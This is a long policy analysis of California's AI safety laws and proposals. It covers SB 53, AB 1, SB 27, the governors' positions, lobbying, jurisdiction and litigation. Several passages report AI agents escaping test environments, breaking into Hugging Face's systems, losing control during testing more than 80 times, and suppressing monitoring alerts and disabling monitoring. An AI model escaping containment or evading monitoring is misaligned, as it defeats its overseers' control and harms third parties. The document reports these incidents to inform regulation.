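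A special session looks more promising for a strong bill. The governor calls it on a stated subject, the 31-day wait does not apply, and a law passed by a simple majority takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends. Newsom said the package would more likely be signed in "a special session that Governor Becerra calls", according to Focal News' *Newsom to Fast-Track AI Safety Rules as California Transition Looms* (2026). Lawmakers would have to reintroduce the bills in that session.

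California's special session on oil company profits shows that the state can pass a law quickly, but also that a limit left to an agency may be delayed. The session opened in December 2022, and the resulting law passed in late March 2023 and took effect on 26 June. But instead of enacting the penalty on excess profits that Newsom had proposed, lawmakers gave the California Energy Commission the power to set one, and in 2025 the commission put off using that power for five years. SB 27 would likewise leave important limits to a state agency's discretion. Advocates who want a real slowdown should therefore try to write at least one limit into the law itself, such as the delay on using new models for research.

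Opponents could also try to delay an ordinary law by referendum. They would have 90 days from its enactment to collect signatures equal to 5 per cent of the votes cast in the last election for governor, and AI companies can easily afford to pay people to collect them. If opponents collect enough, the law is suspended until voters decide, which could be in November 2028. Urgency laws are exempt, so passing a bill by the required two-thirds vote would protect it from a referendum as well as bring it into force sooner.

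The earlier comparison with Congress assumed that a California law would keep 70 per cent of its value after delay. That seems too high for an ordinary bill if AI automates most of AI research during 2027, as Jurkovic expects. If waiting until January 2028 reduced the figure to 30 per cent, one more advocate in California would remove about 0.020 per cent of total risk, slightly less than the 0.023 per cent estimated for Congress after the midterms. On Jurkovic's timeline, the case for California therefore depends on a special session or another fast route, though someone with longer timelines can accept the ordinary calendar.

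### What the state can do without a new law

A governor can direct state agencies, set conditions on what they buy and prepare for laws that have not yet passed. The further order that Newsom announced on 1 December would use these powers, and he planned to issue it the following week, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws*. White's report on the new bills, published on 8 December, did not mention the order, so Newsom may not yet have issued it. The order would place no duty on the companies, but it could save months if it let the Office of Emergency Services start hiring and drafting procedures before the legislature voted.

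Emergency powers are much stronger. If the governor proclaims a state of emergency because of a disaster or extreme peril, the resulting orders have the force of law. These powers could be useful after an AI system had caused serious damage in California. Using them to stop a company from training a model before any damage had occurred would stretch them, and the company would sue.

The attorney general can also act under existing law. On 15 November Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). If he wins, or OpenAI settles, the company may have to change how it tests models, and other developers would take notice. But a lawsuit is a poor substitute for a rule that every developer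 must follow, because it comes after the harm, applies directly to one company and can last for years.

### Can the state run such a regime?

Besides the verification and registry work, the Government Operations Agency already has to give the legislature a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, by 1 January 2027, according to its *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*. The Office of Emergency Services would need to build even more expertise. It mainly handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and under the new bills it would have to judge whether a model was escaping control and how fast AI research should proceed.

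The small number of companies makes this more manageable. If SB 27's monthly reports came from five laboratories, the office would receive 60 a year. If ten companies counted as large developers under AB 1 and each needed six evaluators, the state would have to find 60 people. Finding qualified evaluators would be difficult, because the companies compete for the same specialists and pay far more than a state agency can. Using staff from private verification organisations would get around state pay scales, but the Government Operations Agency does not have to publish even the application criteria until May. A law that took effect that month could easily have no approved evaluators ready.

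California could instead set up a specialised regulator. A ballot measure that the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed in January would have created an independent California AI Safety Commission with authority over frontier AI companies. A commission could build expertise that an emergency agency lacks, but it would need time to appoint members, hire staff and write rules. For anyone who expects dangerous AI within a year or so, adding a few very good technical advisers to the existing emergency agency is more realistic.

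Advocates can also design the law around this shortage. The state could require incident reports within 24 hours, monthly computing reports and a fixed delay on using new models for research before it has a full team of evaluators. Quarterly caps and capability limits need much more expertise, so the state could phase them in later. If it started everything at once, its first emergency order might rest on a judgement that nobody in the office was qualified to make.

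## How far does the strategy depend on one state's politics?

In California, a governor who opposes a bill can nearly always stop it. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it has not done so for more than 40 years, and SB 1047 passed the Assembly six votes short of that margin. The same party controls the governor's office and both chambers, and its leaders raise money from the industry they would regulate. A strategy built on Sacramento could therefore fail because of one person's ambitions or one group of donors. SB 53 is the best evidence for this objection, because the bill lost much of its content before it reached the governor.

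### How SB 53 was weakened

The version of SB 53 that first passed the Senate mainly protected whistleblowers and set out plans for a public computing cluster. Before the bill was narrowed, Wiener added transparency requirements for the largest companies, which Encode AI welcomed as a way to turn those companies' voluntary commitments into law.

The cuts came in two rounds near the end of the session. According to Winshell's (2025) San Francisco Public Press article, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, an Assembly committee that decides in secret which bills go forward released a weaker version of the bill on 29 August. By 5 September, dozens more deletions and additions had followed. The table shows the main changes, as listed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

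| Provision | Before the cuts | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine per violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Open to the public | Confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Annual revenue that triggers the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
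| Power to change which developers are covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| False statements about catastrophic risk | Forbidden | Forbidden unless made reasonably and in good faith |

The loss of protection for contractors matters because a contractor may be the one who discovers a dangerous capability. The Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that AI companies often hire contractors for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. California's general whistleblower law also covers only employees, so these contractors may have no protection under either law.

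The committee wrote that legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", but it did not match each change to an opponent. Wiener's communications director said the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. When the San Francisco Public Press asked who had requested what, a spokesperson said the office could not answer. The newspaper then requested the legislative records but received only letters to other committees, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

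Those letters show that opponents strongly objected to the early whistleblower protections. Business groups had also objected to the fines and disclosures. They wanted changes like the ones they got, but nobody has shown that a particular company or trade group got a particular provision cut.

OpenAI made one public request. On 11 August its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. The final law gave OpenAI much less, since it accepts only an equivalent federal rule on incident reports.

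Newsom's role in shaping SB 53 is better documented than any company's. Johnson's *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reports that Encode, a co-sponsor, said the governor's office had helped to shape the final amendments. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quotes Wiener thanking Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation". A California governor cannot rewrite a bill, but Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier, so the sponsors had good reason to ask what he would sign. They couldn't be sure of his signature even after the audits were removed from the bill. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had opposed SB 1047, put the chance that SB 53 would become law that September at about 75 per cent.

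Moving to another state would not remove this problem. After New York's legislature passes a bill, the governor can hold it until the end of the year and bargain over changes. The San Francisco Public Press reported that technology lobbyists used that delay to weaken the RAISE Act. In California, the bargaining at least took place before the final votes, so legislators knew what they were approving.

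### Why Newsom changed his position

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, signed SB 53 in 2025, and by November 2026 was promoting a power to shut down dangerous models and a cap on recursive self-improvement. Advocates need to know why his position changed, because a governor persuaded by evidence is more dependable than one who saw an electoral advantage.

Much of the apparent change comes from differences between the bills. SB 53 left out most of what made SB 1047 costly to companies, and SB 813 is voluntary, as Senator McNerney's office notes. *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the two laws on independent verification that Newsom signed in September 2026. Anthropic had also backed SB 53 more firmly than SB 1047. Newsom may therefore have judged each bill by much the same test, whether at least one leading developer could accept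 it.

That test can't explain the November recommendations, since a cap on recursive self-improvement would go further than anything in SB 1047. Incidents involving AI models explain them better. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) linked Newsom's September order to alarm over rogue AI and said it revived parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed. By November, models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms in dozens of cases, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). Newsom had asked for empirical evidence in his veto message, and these cases provided some. But they came too late to explain why he signed SB 53.

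Public opinion is a weaker explanation. SB 1047 already had widespread support across the political spectrum, according to Transformer, but Newsom vetoed it. Voters may care more about the subject now, though. Wolffe described growing scepticism and fear of AI companies when Newsom announced his next order in December.

Newsom is also widely expected to run for president in 2028. In the week of his September order, Kamala Harris called for slowing down advanced AI development, and Illinois governor JB Pritzker promoted his own state's law. Curi argued that Newsom would not stay out of the debate. Competition with Harris and Pritzker would explain his timing and his attacks on Trump. But in 2025, people used the same ambition to explain why he might veto SB 53. Jim Steyer, the founder of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said of Newsom, "He needs money from the tech industry."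 If ambition can explain both a veto and a signature, it is little help in predicting his decisions unless one also knows whether he needs voters or donors more.

The incidents probably did the most to change what Newsom was willing to propose, and his rivals gave him a reason to propose it loudly. However, recommending a strong law is much easier for him than signing one. After the November report, AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, urged him to call a special session or use his existing powers, but he expected to leave any special session to his successor. Newsom leaves office on 4 January 2027, so he will probably never have to decide whether to sign a bill like SB 27.

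### What Becerra has and hasn't promised

That decision will fall to Xavier Becerra, who said little about it during the campaign. On 18 September, the day Newsom issued his order, neither Becerra nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, had committed to firm policies on AI safety, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). The policies they left open included two requirements Newsom had called for that day.

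Xavier Becerra's campaign platform *Artificial Intelligence* promised to enforce California's existing rules, close gaps in them and strengthen them as the technology changed. It mentioned harms from AI that "operates beyond human oversight", but named no new duty for frontier developers. It promised industry a say in the rules without letting it capture the process. Becerra was cautious about other subjects too. CalMatters reported, for example, that he wanted more housing but would not say how many homes he would deliver. His vagueness on AI is therefore weak evidence of whether he privately opposed strict rules.

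The Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, endorsed the Democrat Tom Steyer before the June primary. His campaign's announcement, *Secure AI Project Endorses Tom Steyer for Governor*, quoted the group's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, who called Steyer the only candidate with an explicit AI policy plan. The plan included mandatory testing before release and minimum safety standards. Steyer lost, and Becerra and Hilton went on to the general election.

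Becerra has been much more specific since he won. His platform claimed that California already had the country's strongest AI safety laws. In November he said that the state "does not yet have the strongest" and that this would begin to change in January, according to the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026). He intends to move quickly with the legislature to enact safety standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". He has thus adopted much of what the Secure AI Project, which passed him over, wanted from Steyer.

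Becerra did not mention a cap on recursive self-improvement, although the report he praised recommended one. He promised only to "calibrate further where the evidence says we need to". His four commitments closely match AB 1 and leave him free to oppose SB 27. Advocates who mainly want independent evaluators have good reason to be optimistic, but those who want to slow AI development still need a governor who will commit to that.

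A special session would give Becerra even more control, because the legislature could pass laws only on the subjects he chose for it. If he limited the session to testing and incident reports, SB 27 would have to go through the slower ordinary process, however many legislators supported it. When Wolffe asked about a special session on 1 December, Becerra's spokesman did not immediately respond.

Becerra can also cancel Newsom's executive orders. Alex Alben, who teaches law at the University of California, Los Angeles, made this point in the Daily Bruin's *California’s AI regulations could shift with November governor’s race, experts say* (2026), adding that such orders have limited reach. Becerra's praise for the November report makes a reversal unlikely. But he could slow the preparations by giving them less staff or attention, which would be much harder for outsiders to notice.

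### Money from companies and safety groups

The AI industry spends enough on politics to worry any legislator. In August 2025, Leading the Future, a political committee backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, announced more than $100 million in commitments. Meta put $20 million into its own committee for California races. OpenAI also hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with links to the Democrats within a year, according to a Politico report that Transformer cited.

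Safety groups have raised less. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That is a sixth of what Leading the Future and Meta had announced by then, counting their commitments in full. The gift is the safety side's largest known, and it came from a company that the side's preferred laws would regulate.

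Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, as its first target after he entered a race for Congress in New York. Scott Wiener also entered a congressional race, in San Francisco. A campaign against the author of a safety law can influence other legislators whether or not it defeats him, because they learn that sponsoring such a bill may make them targets too. The threat is probably strongest for members who plan to seek higher office, who are often the most ambitious sponsors.

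The companies are divided, both as donors and in the positions they take. According to Curi, Anthropic supports a Massachusetts bill that would require independent evaluations of models every four months, while OpenAI wants to narrow it. OpenAI dropped its opposition to California's verification bills in September 2026. These divisions help advocates when at least one large company will accept a rule, but they would help much less with a limit on research computing, which would hurt every leading laboratory.

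Becerra's donors are a reasonable concern, but there is little evidence that they control his AI policy. Steyer's rival campaign said other candidates were being "bank-rolled by Big Tech" but named nobody. A better test will come when AI companies take positions on AB 1. If Becerra signs it over the objections of OpenAI and Google, the idea that donors set the limits of California law will look much weaker.

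The strategy now depends less on a single legislator. Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, so losing him in 2025 could have ended the effort. The new bills come from Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, Josh Becker and other lawmakers, and the attorney general has joined as a sponsor.

### Does California make AI safety a Democratic cause?

Newsom often presents California's rules as an answer to Trump. In November he accused the president of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". Republicans who hear about AI safety mainly from a likely Democratic presidential candidate may decide the issue is not for them. This is a serious worry for anyone who also wants a federal law.

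Polls do not show that the public has divided along party lines over AI safety. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. The Pew Research Center found the same year that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The gap was wider on trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, which 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats expressed. Republicans may be more trusting because their own party runs the government.

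These surveys predate the most dramatic incidents and California's most aggressive proposals, and they asked about AI rules in general. A better test would describe the same rule to two random groups of Republicans and tell only one group that it came from California. If support were much lower in that group, the link to California would clearly be hurting the rule among Republicans. Until someone runs such an experiment, the claim that California is turning Republican voters against AI safety is conjecture.

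Votes in Sacramento are hard to interpret. The first Senate vote on SB 53 was 37 to 0, and Democrats held only 30 seats, so at least seven Republicans supported it. The final vote was 29 to 8. Senator Wiener had added the main duties on frontier developers between the two votes, so the senators were voting on very different bills, and the drop in support does not necessarily mean the subject became partisan. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Wiener's office, called the final passage bipartisan. The totals alone cannot confirm that, because Democrats had enough seats in each chamber to supply every vote in favour.

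Republican officials disagree about AI regulation. Hilton told the Daily Bruin that California's early AI laws could slow innovation, but he wanted guardrails to protect children, prevent fraud and safeguard intellectual property. In June 2025, Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other Republican governors asked Congress to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws. Curi reports that Republican candidates for governor in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin have used public anger about data centres against their opponents. These examples show that Republicans can oppose AI companies without feeling that they have joined Newsom's side, though none amounts to support for embedded evaluators or a cap on research computing.

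The White House opposed a Republican's bill in Utah, which suggests that it would resist strict state rules even if California had never passed any. California's prominence may make this opposition easier to explain to Republican voters, but did not cause it. Advocates can reduce the risk with little effort by recruiting Republican co-authors and asking Democratic allies to spend less time attacking Trump when they present a bill. Newsom has little reason to tone down his attacks if he is running for president.

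### Why one-party control can help

Depending on one party can be an advantage when that party wants to act. In 2025 Democrats held 60 of the 80 Assembly seats and 30 of the 40 Senate seats, more than the two-thirds needed to pass a bill with an urgency clause, which makes it take effect immediately. A California bill therefore needs no Republican votes, even with an urgency clause, while a federal bill realistically needs some.

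The governor's race was predictable for the same reason. Registered Democrats vastly outnumber Republicans in the state, according to LAist's *Democrat Xavier Becerra coasts to victory over Republican Steve Hilton* (2026). Becerra won nearly 60 per cent of the vote, according to Bradley and Fortin-Caldera's *Xavier Becerra elected as California’s next governor, AP projects* (2026). An organisation that planned for another Democratic governor was taking a small risk, much smaller than if it had planned around which party would control Congress.

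But Democratic dominance helps advocates pass a law more than it helps them pass a strong one. Both SB 1047 and SB 53 won large majorities, and how much the governor would accept decided the outcome each time. Repeated attempts may not help much. If Becerra had an independent 60 per cent chance of signing a strong bill each year, the chance of at least one success in three attempts would be about 94 per cent. If the 60 per cent reflects uncertainty about whether he is willing to sign such a bill, the chance would still be 60 per cent after three attempts. Newsom's record falls between these cases, because he changed his mind, but only after two years and a series of alarming incidents.

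Democrats' secure hold on the governorship also makes it difficult to punish a governor for a veto. Few Democrats would vote for a Republican because of AI policy, so the real contest is the June primary, and Becerra will not face another until 2030. Until then, advocates will have to rely on groups that a Democratic governor cannot easily ignore. The Service Employees International Union, one of the most powerful unions in the state, supported SB 53, according to Johnson. Its support for AB 1 or SB 27 would probably influence Becerra more than another letter from AI researchers.

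## Does a California law govern what the companies do nationwide?

Becerra's signature would matter far more if the law changed how companies build AI models for everyone, not only how they serve Californians. That depends mainly on what the law regulates. A company can follow a rule about its users only in California, but it trains each model only once, so a rule about training can affect users in every state.

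### Development duties and user duties

Training a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and produces a single set of weights. Copies of those weights answer questions from both California and Florida. Suppose California requires a San Francisco developer to test whether its model can help with biological weapons. The model has no separate Californian part to test. The developer could train a second model for Californians, but that would cost about as much again and leave the first model untested on its servers. The cheapest way to comply is to test the one model, which means Floridians also get a tested model.

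A development duty governs how a company trains, tests, secures or internally uses a model, while a user duty governs how the company treats the people it serves or what the model tells them. For example, California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires operators to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to software. A company can recognise Californians from their account details and show the reminder only to them. It may show the reminder to everyone because that is simpler, but it can later limit it to Californians.

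The table sorts the main duties in the three California measures. It is based on the enacted text in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) and on White's and Mowshowitz's accounts of the two new bills.

| Duty | Measure | What it attaches to | Could a company confine it to California? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | SB 53 | Development and internal use | No |
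| Transparency report with each new model | SB 53 | Release | Hardly, since the report is on a public website |
| Incident reports and summaries of internal risks | SB 53 | Mostly development | No, but only California receives them |
| Whistleblower protection | SB 53 | Employment | Probably, by limiting it to staff who work in the state |
| Embedded evaluators and risk assessments | AB 1 | Development | No |
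| Emergency orders | AB 1 | Depends on the order | Not if the order is to contain a model; yes if it is to stop serving Californians |
| Computing reports, research caps, minimum safety spending, delay on using new models for research | SB 27 | Development | No |
| State power to limit deployment | SB 27 | Release | Possibly, by withdrawing the model only there |

Nearly all of these are development duties, so the three measures suit a national strategy much better than a chatbot law would. The whistleblower section fits that strategy least well, because state employment law mainly protects people who work in the state. A safety researcher in a company's New York or London office may not be able to rely on it.

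### What gives California a hold on a company

A California court can hear any claim against a company headquartered there. If the company is headquartered elsewhere, the claim must be connected with something it does in California. This test is fairly easy to meet. In 2021 the US Supreme Court let Montana's courts hear a case about a crash there involving a Ford first sold in another state, because Ford sold and serviced the same model in Montana. Microsoft and Amazon, both based in Washington state, sell AI services to Californians and could expect similar treatment.

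Getting a company into court is only half the task, because the statute also has to cover what the company did. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer sets no condition on where the training takes place. California courts presume that a state law doesn't apply to conduct elsewhere unless the legislature evidently meant it to. The presumption hardly helps OpenAI, whose leaders make their decisions in San Francisco. Microsoft could argue that SB 53 covers the models it offers to Californians but not its internal research in Washington. (The Constitution sets separate limits on how far a state may regulate conduct beyond its borders.)

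The ballot measure for a California AI Safety Commission used a different test. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, it covered companies that "conduct substantial AI research and development activities in California". That test gives the state a strong reason to regulate the research, but a company can avoid it by moving its researchers. A test based on sales is harder to avoid, but it gives the state less claim over models that a company never sells. AB 1 and SB 27 would work best if they covered any company that meets either test.

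### Would the companies leave?

In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave. The next month, when Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to oppose the restructuring, he said OpenAI had committed to staying in the state. But a company can keep its headquarters in San Francisco and still move much of its research elsewhere.

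A company that moves its headquarters out of California can still be subject to the state's laws if it keeps selling to Californians. Tesla moved its headquarters from Palo Alto to Texas in 2021, but the following year California's Department of Motor Vehicles brought a case over how it advertised its driver-assistance software in the state. To avoid California's laws completely, an AI company would have to leave the state and also stop selling there.

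No company would withdraw from California to avoid publishing a safety framework, because leaving would be very expensive. California has the fourth-largest economy in the world, according to the Governor of California (2025). Anthropic reported $17 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing. If a tenth of that came from Californians, which is only a guess, Anthropic would give up $1.7 billion a quarter by withdrawing. It would also cut off software companies in the state that build products on its models for customers worldwide.

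However, Lidiard, Vereschak and colleagues (2026) noted in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* that frontier developers had sometimes released new models late in those large markets or not at all. A delay costs a company much less than a permanent withdrawal, and could be used to turn Californian customers against a new law. The company would gain little else while its researchers remained in the state, because most of the duties in AB 1 and SB 27 would still apply.

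The threat to leave is more credible against SB 27 than against SB 53. A company that believes the first laboratory to automate AI research will dominate the industry might value a few months' lead more than several billion dollars in sales. If the other leading laboratories stayed and obeyed a research cap, the one that left would gain the most. But moving thousands of researchers during that race would be disruptive, and many would refuse to go. Companies seem more likely to shift gradually, by hiring in Seattle or London instead of San Francisco and assigning the restricted work to those offices.

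A company could not escape a well-drafted limit by training its models outside California. Companies already do a great deal of their computing in other states. OpenAI uses a vast data centre in Abilene, Texas, and Amazon built one for Anthropic in Indiana. An effective cap would therefore have to cover a company's total computing, since one that counted only chips in California would achieve almost nothing. Such a cap would still bind OpenAI in Texas because the state would be regulating the company itself. The evaluators would need access to records from every site.

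A company could also try to avoid the law by splitting itself up. SB 53 combines the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, but the developer is whichever "person" trained the model. A separate research company in Nevada could train the models and license them to its sister company in California. A new law should count affiliates' research and computing as well as their revenue.

The hardest case is a company that has moved its research out of California and uses its best model only internally, to build the next one. California has no sale of that model to regulate, and neither the researchers nor the computers are in the state. It could perhaps bar the company from selling its other products in California until the company complied, but that would be much more aggressive than any law the state has passed. California's power over recursive self-improvement therefore depends on the researchers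 staying. Its power over products is more secure because it depends mostly on the companies' customers in the state, who are much less likely to move.

The earlier comparison with Congress assumed that a California law would govern 80 per cent of frontier development. That figure seems reasonable for AB 1, which would mainly miss Chinese developers with no staff and little revenue in the state, but it may be too high for a strict research cap. If companies moved enough work out of the state to reduce the figure to 50 per cent, an extra advocate in California would remove about 0.03 per cent of total risk instead of 0.047 per cent. That is still slightly more than the 0.023 per cent estimated for Congress after the midterms, provided the law took effect early.

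### SB 53's first year

A law can cover a company's conduct everywhere without changing that conduct. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published one before the law took effect. The frameworks companies published in 2026 are therefore poor evidence of a California effect. Better evidence would be a company keeping a promise it would otherwise have dropped.

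The companies' promises vary, and specific ones aren't always strict. In August 2025 xAI set a numerical limit on dishonesty, but it only called for a model to lie less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. OpenAI's April 2025 framework had detailed categories of dangerous capability, but it also allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A duty to follow a framework does little good if the framework lets the company relax its requirements whenever a competitor does.

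These documents can be hard to enforce because a company can usually interpret its own rules in a way that makes it compliant. In February 2026, for example, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods.

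Outsiders can learn even less about incidents. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will release anonymised summaries only from 2027, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years, so the attorney general could still demand it.

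OpenAI has told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Unless someone was hurt, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of these incidents as a loss of control. In October 2026 OpenAI also disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That looks closer to the kind of deception that SB 53 covers even without actual harm, but the company first judges whether it raised catastrophic risk enough to report.

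The Carnegie Endowment's November report on SB 53, by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven colleagues, concluded that California's early choices would shape how it manages AI risk for years. The state still has to decide how detailed the frameworks must be, which companies to cover, and how to sort urgent incident reports from minor ones. The report calls the law a critical first step but recommends that California ensure the government hears about serious incidents, build up its supply of outside evaluators, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. The 80 losses of control are particularly good support for the recommendation about incidents.

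Two of the report's authors have since changed jobs, illustrating the competition for experts. Michael Chen went to the Office of Emergency Services, which runs the reporting system. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead the governor's 2025 working group, went to Anthropic.

### The lawsuit against OpenAI

California's most serious attempt to change how a frontier developer works relies on laws much older than SB 53. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In November, Bonta filed suit in San Francisco Superior Court against both OpenAI's business and the non-profit foundation that controls it.

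The complaint's title page cites two laws. The unfair competition law, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised secure test environments and constant oversight, then broke its own policies and continued experiments after seeing evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance, a condition that harms or endangers the community. The alleged nuisance is the way OpenAI develops and tests its models.

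Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the conduct (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An order about testing would impose a duty on how OpenAI develops its models. OpenAI couldn't follow it only for Californians, so a judge in San Francisco could change how the company tests models that it sells everywhere. By contrast, the suits that at least eight states had already brought against OpenAI mostly concern what ChatGPT tells its users.

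OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the incident, and to its stronger safeguards. But Bonta's complaint alleges that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

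Pusateri's point about other laboratories is a fair criticism of relying on lawsuits but a weak defence, since a practice can be dangerous even if competitors share it. The nuisance claim is easier to challenge, because a court would have to treat the risk of future AI incidents as a present danger to the public. But California's courts have been unusually willing to stretch nuisance doctrine. In 2017 an appeals court largely upheld an order that three companies pay to remove lead paint from homes, decades after they had promoted it.

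The case is still in its earliest stage. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, and there was no ruling when White mentioned the suit on 8 December, about three weeks after Bonta filed it. White added that the attorney general's office was also monitoring whether developers complied with SB 53.

### A fine worth eight minutes of revenue

Bonta's choice of older laws makes more sense given how small SB 53's fines are relative to Anthropic's revenue. The maximum fine is $1 million, and Anthropic, with revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, took in that much in just under eight minutes. Even if a court counted every day of a violation separately, which SB 53 does not clearly allow, the fines for the quarter would total only $92 million, or about 0.5% of revenue.

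A company deciding whether to skip a promised test would compare the fine with the cost of delay. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 5 per cent and the test would delay it by a week, Anthropic would lose about $65 million in sales. Even if the attorney general were certain to find out and win, the fine would be about $1 million, or 1/65 of the cost of the delay.

Other laws allow much larger penalties. The European Union can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual revenue, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter revenue rate. California's unfair competition law allows only $2,500 per violation, but a court can count each misleading communication separately. Johnson & Johnson came to owe about $302 million this way in 2022, for misleading statements about its pelvic mesh implants. If a judge found that OpenAI had misled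 100,000 Californians and counted each as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $250 million.

SB 53 can help with such cases even when its own fine is trivial. A false statement in a company's published framework can become evidence in a consumer or investor lawsuit. If a company ignores its framework and someone gets hurt, the victim's lawyers can show the jury what the company had promised. This legal risk also gives companies a reason to promise as little as they can, so the baseline standards in the Governor of California's November proposals would be valuable.

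Companies have other reasons to obey a law with small fines. Banks and hospitals may not want to buy from a supplier that the state has publicly accused of breaking a safety law. A scandal would also make it easier for Bauer-Kahan and Becker to pass their stricter bills. A company that sells in Europe has little extra work to do, because EU rules already require much of the same documentation. These pressures work best for duties that are easy to meet, such as publishing a report. They would be far too weak to enforce SB 27's research caps, which could cause a company to lose its lead.

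Employees may be the best safeguard against a company that quietly breaks its promises. If safety staff sue over retaliation and win, SB 53 lets the court make the company pay their legal fees. Dozens of people may know that a laboratory skipped a test, and managers can't be sure that all of them will keep quiet, so a secret violation is risky. But a company can still break the rule openly and pay the fine.

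## Would California's rules survive in court?

Companies have had little reason to sue over SB 53, because it costs them little to obey. As of early December 2026, neither a developer nor the federal government appears to have challenged it in court. AB 1 and SB 27 would give companies much more reason to sue. A laboratory that stood to lose months of research would spend millions on lawyers. Moses also expects the federal government to resist any binding safety requirement.

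A company that sues usually asks for a preliminary injunction, which stops the state from enforcing a law until the case ends. To get one, it must show, among other things, that it will probably win and that it would suffer irreparable harm without one. On Jurkovic's timeline, this early ruling matters more than the final judgment, which could be years away.

### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states. Courts infer from this power a limit, called the dormant Commerce Clause, on state laws that burden such trade, even where Congress has not acted. Its main rule forbids states from favouring their own businesses over competitors from elsewhere. California's AI laws do not do this, and their heaviest costs fall on Californian companies.

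The leading case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork eaten in the state comes from elsewhere. Producers argued that they sell the parts of each pig in many states, so the ban would force them to change how they farmed for the whole country. An AI company could make almost exactly the same argument about a model it trains once and sells everywhere.

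The Supreme Court ruled for California by 5 votes to 4, and all nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws with large effects beyond the state's borders. But the decision left companies two arguments. The first is that a law's burden on interstate trade outweighs its local benefits. Six justices still wanted courts to weigh the two, and five thought the pork producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. The second, older argument is that a state may not directly control transactions wholly outside its borders. A federal appeals court relied on it in 2025 to keep blocking a Minnesota law on generic drug prices.

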